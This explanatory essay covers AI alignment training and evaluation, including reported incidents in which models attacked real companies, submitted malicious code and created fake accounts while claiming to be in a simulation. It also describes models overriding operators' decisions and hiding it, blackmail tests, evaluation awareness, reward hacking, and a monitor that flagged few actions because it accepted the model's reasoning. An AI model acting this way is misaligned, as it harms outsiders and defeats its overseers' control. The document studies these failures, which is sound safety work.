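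Li and colleagues compared a short set of rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions improved behavior in the agent tests, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the short version, 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations.

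Results from OpenAI also suggest that training doesn't always need many contexts. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations. When the added training used only conversations about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. But the rest of its training was broad, and the paper doesn't report results for the same amount of added training spread over more subjects, which might have worked better.

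Training a model on examples of good AI behavior may achieve little without the right training afterward. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents, many of them fictional, about AIs that behave well and why. After further training in math and coding, the model scored no better on agent tests than one that had not been trained on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Their documents described the character they wanted, and they followed them with ordinary chat training. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

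Later training can also undo the gains. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but they used environments aimed at harmless behavior, which were unlikely to weaken it. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model that had received alignment training like that of Li and colleagues and trained it further on harmless, unrelated data. The extra training could erase the good behavior while leaving the model's abilities intact.

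The quality of the answers probably explains more of the improvement than variety of context does. Context still matters, since tool definitions are a known difference between chat and agent use, and adding them to existing environments takes little work. Explanations seem more useful for situations that nobody thought to generate.

### New scenarios and outside attackers

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are limited evidence of safety because the models may recognize the test. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results on these tests because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. The scenarios are also well known by now. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated a blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario with four recent models from three developers.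 None took the harmful action, and the paper calls for harder and less public tests.

In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the model works at a fictional AI laboratory and has objected to an experiment, but the project leader has decided to go ahead. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Opus models told the team each time, and such open interference is much less serious than blackmail. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them.

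Lynch and colleagues caution against using these rates to rank models, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their work is a useful comparison because an adaptive attacker would search in a similar way. Opus 4.5 passed a fixed set of scenarios but then overrode its operators in a scenario that people had refined partly by testing it on Opus 4.5.

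All these scenarios are synthetic, like the environments used for training, and they test what a model does when it has its own reason to misbehave. An agent that would never blackmail anyone could still follow a hidden instruction it mistakes for its user's. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure resistance to prompt injection, so their results don't show that training on advice would improve it.

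Pan and colleagues found a possible connection between agents' compliance with harmful requests and their vulnerability to prompt injections. Their safeguard, SafeKeep, first has the model judge whether a request is safe, with the tool definitions written as plain text. If the model judges it safe, the agent carries it out with the definitions in their usual format. On average over four models, SafeKeep raised refusals of harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and cut the success rate of prompt injections on a benchmark from 25.6% to 2.5%. A similar check that kept the usual format worked less well, so the format appears to weaken resistance to both. Safety training that includes tool definitions might therefore help against injections too, but these figures don't test that because SafeKeep involves no training.

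## Models that behave differently when they think a situation is simulated

A model may behave well in the blackmail scenario only because it recognizes the scenario as a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models seemed to mistake the real internet for part of a simulation.

### The July and August incidents

The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had left the internet open through a misconfiguration. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's public products have.

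Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It realized the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had reasoned early in the run that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, recognized that the company was real, and stopped.

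On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident from its own tests. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain this one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

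Tests before release had given little warning. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, and the model had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. An agent can evidently resist other people's attacks very well and still attack outsiders itself.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic at first considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated.

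A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two failings in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in that they may have interpreted signs of reality in whatever way let them keep believing in the simulation. The other was recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. The test setup also contributed, since the models had been told they had no internet access, and finding it may have made them doubt that what they saw was real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether the internet is real or simulated.

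As of August 31, Anthropic still did not know to what extent the models had realized they were on the real internet, whether they had knowingly ignored the signs, or whether motivated reasoning explained why they didn't stop.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) answered some of this and retracted part of the July account. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. It had since shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence as real at about 1% of its steps and described it as part of the simulation at 72%. The model could recognize the evidence when shown each result separately, but apparently not during the task.

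It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew its surroundings were real when it called them simulated. At 19% of the steps where it did so, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text produced output suggesting the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the output can include fabricated details, and it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

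The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on October 20, is separate from that investigation and is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report. The explanation of the four incidents therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic's own analysis.

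### Why more environments may not help

A robot can fail on a real table because the table differs from the simulated ones. A language model can also detect such differences, much as the robot hand's policy inferred the size of a block, and learn to behave one way in environments that look generated and another way in those that look real.

Suppose a developer trains an email agent on inboxes written by a language model, and the messages are all a little too tidy. The agent could learn "never forward passwords" or "never forward passwords when the messages look machine-written". As in CoinRun, more environments from the same generator wouldn't separate the two rules. This shortcut is harder to fix than the one in CoinRun, because people could see where the coin was, but a model may pick up on signs of a simulation that people miss.

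A simple calculation shows what the size of this gap depends on. Let q_test be the share of tests that the agent takes for simulations, and q_real the share of real situations that it takes for simulations. Let h_sim and h_real be how often it does harm when it believes a situation is simulated or real. Then

harm in tests = q_test × h_sim + (1 − q_test) × h_real

harm in real use = q_real × h_sim + (1 − q_real) × h_real

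and subtracting the first from the second gives

gap = (q_test − q_real) × (h_real − h_sim)

An agent might recognize 90% of tests and mistake 10% of real situations for tests. If it does harm 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't, it will do harm in 1.9% of tests and 9.1% of real situations.

An agent's behavior in tests will match its behavior in real use if it can't tell the two apart, or if it has learned to act the same way regardless. More realistic tests are meant to achieve the first, and training for consistent behavior the second.

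The gap can also be negative, as when an agent is careless only in what it thinks is a simulation. Tests then overstate the danger, but the agent can still do harm in real use if it sometimes mistakes a real situation for a simulation. For example, if it does harm in 30% of the situations it believes are simulated and in no others, and it mistakes 5% of real situations for simulations, it will do harm in 1.5% of real situations.

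### How well models recognize tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both scored higher on agent transcripts than on chats, which is a problem for anyone who trains or tests agents in simulated environments.

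A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider that possibility unprompted, so Anthropic looks for signs of this in a model's internal activity. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test.

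A newer measure counts only transcripts in which a judge model concludes that evaluation awareness shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. These shares are evidence about q_test, but the gap also depends on the difference between h_real and h_sim.

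### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tried to measure that difference in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed greatly from the training.

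| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, which weakens the evidence that the training transferred to new environments. To test whether this awareness mattered, OpenAI and Apollo altered the reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the models reasoned that they were in a test, and more common when that awareness was missing. OpenAI and Apollo therefore can't rule out that awareness produced part of the thirtyfold drop. But these results don't justify attributing the whole drop to awareness, since the models were often aware of the tests before the training too.

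In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program uses, only when it believed it was being evaluated. When they suppressed that belief by altering the model's internal activity, it wrote code as if it were in real use, even if the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. Anthropic used a similar technique on Sonnet 4.5 before its release and found that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested increased misbehavior in some cases.

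In these experiments, believing they were being tested made models behave better, while in the July incidents the belief that a situation was simulated accompanied harm. These are arguably different beliefs, because a model that thinks someone is grading its honesty has a reason to be honest, while one that thinks a company is imaginary may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone.

### When the belief made little difference

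Anthropic also replayed the July incidents from points shortly before or during the attacks, after changing what the models had seen or thought:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Went ahead in about 45% of replays | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
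| Internal research model | The thought that the situation was real | Stopped in 5.5% of replays | 100% |
| Internal research model | The thought that the situation was simulated | Stopped in 5.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Used the company's system in about 69% | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | About 69% | About 23%, almost all of it only reading |
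| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | About 69% | 0% |

The first row is the best evidence that the model's belief doesn't explain everything. The added signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and its behavior depended on permission rather than realism. Only the internal research model behaved as assumed in the formula. Even for that model, adding a neutral thought raised the share of replays in which it stopped to 14%, so interrupting its reasoning had some effect by itself.

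The 5.5% figure also undermines the July account's hopeful observation that the most recent of the three models stopped on its own. In most replays from that moment, the model continued for at least ten more steps.

A model's tendency to continue what it is already doing may explain some of the behavior that its beliefs about the situation don't. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the exercise, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours, longer than most training environments last, and Anthropic is now adding tests that run for thousands of turns.

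AISI's own investigation supports the same conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

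### Whether newer models are better

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so it is unclear whether they would behave well on the real internet or convince themselves that it is fake too. The people in these simulations also sent messages that read as if a language model had written them, which is the kind of shared feature that reveals that an environment is generated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because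 they knew they were being evaluated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated. That seems right, because Mythos 5's stated belief had little to do with the evidence available to it. The belief can also mislead automated overseers. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the July incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

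### Tests built from real use

OpenAI's method of replaying recent ChatGPT conversations uses messages from real people, so it avoids the signs of a generated test. It has also revealed misbehavior that nobody had thought to test for, such as GPT-5.1 sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information.

Agents still need a simulator, but developers can at least measure how realistic it is. Anthropic's procedure of showing a model one tool result at a time would work for this. If a fresh copy of the model judges 79% of results from the internet to be real but only 30% of results from a simulator, the developer knows how much the simulator must improve and which results to fix first. A perfect score would not prove that the simulator is realistic, since a model may recognize a simulation from the whole sequence of results even when no single result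 reveals it.

### Training the model to behave the same either way

The other approach is to change what training rewards so that the model is careful whether or not it believes a situation is simulated. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. In one, it paid with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway". Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The behavior became rarer during training, so the rewards probably didn't teach it directly. Still, Anthropic suspects that training mostly in simulations may bias its models toward assuming they are in one when unsure.

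Producing environments quickly can make this worse. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating them faster than it could check them. During a freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It later trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, that version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did.

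Anthropic also makes environments that teach restraint. It makes an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. In one comparison, two versions of Mythos 5 continued training from the same midway point, and a judge model scored their biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average score fell from about 5.2 at that point to 2.8 in the version trained on a broader set of these environments and to 4.1 in the released model.

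This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of training environments affects how an agent treats outsiders. The broader set also gave the models more practice in restraint, so the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The scores also come from simulated tests that the models may have recognized. Anthropic had early versions of such environments ready when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the version it released, which it now considers a mistake. It left them out partly because they seemed to make the model lazier and employees found the version without them much more usable.
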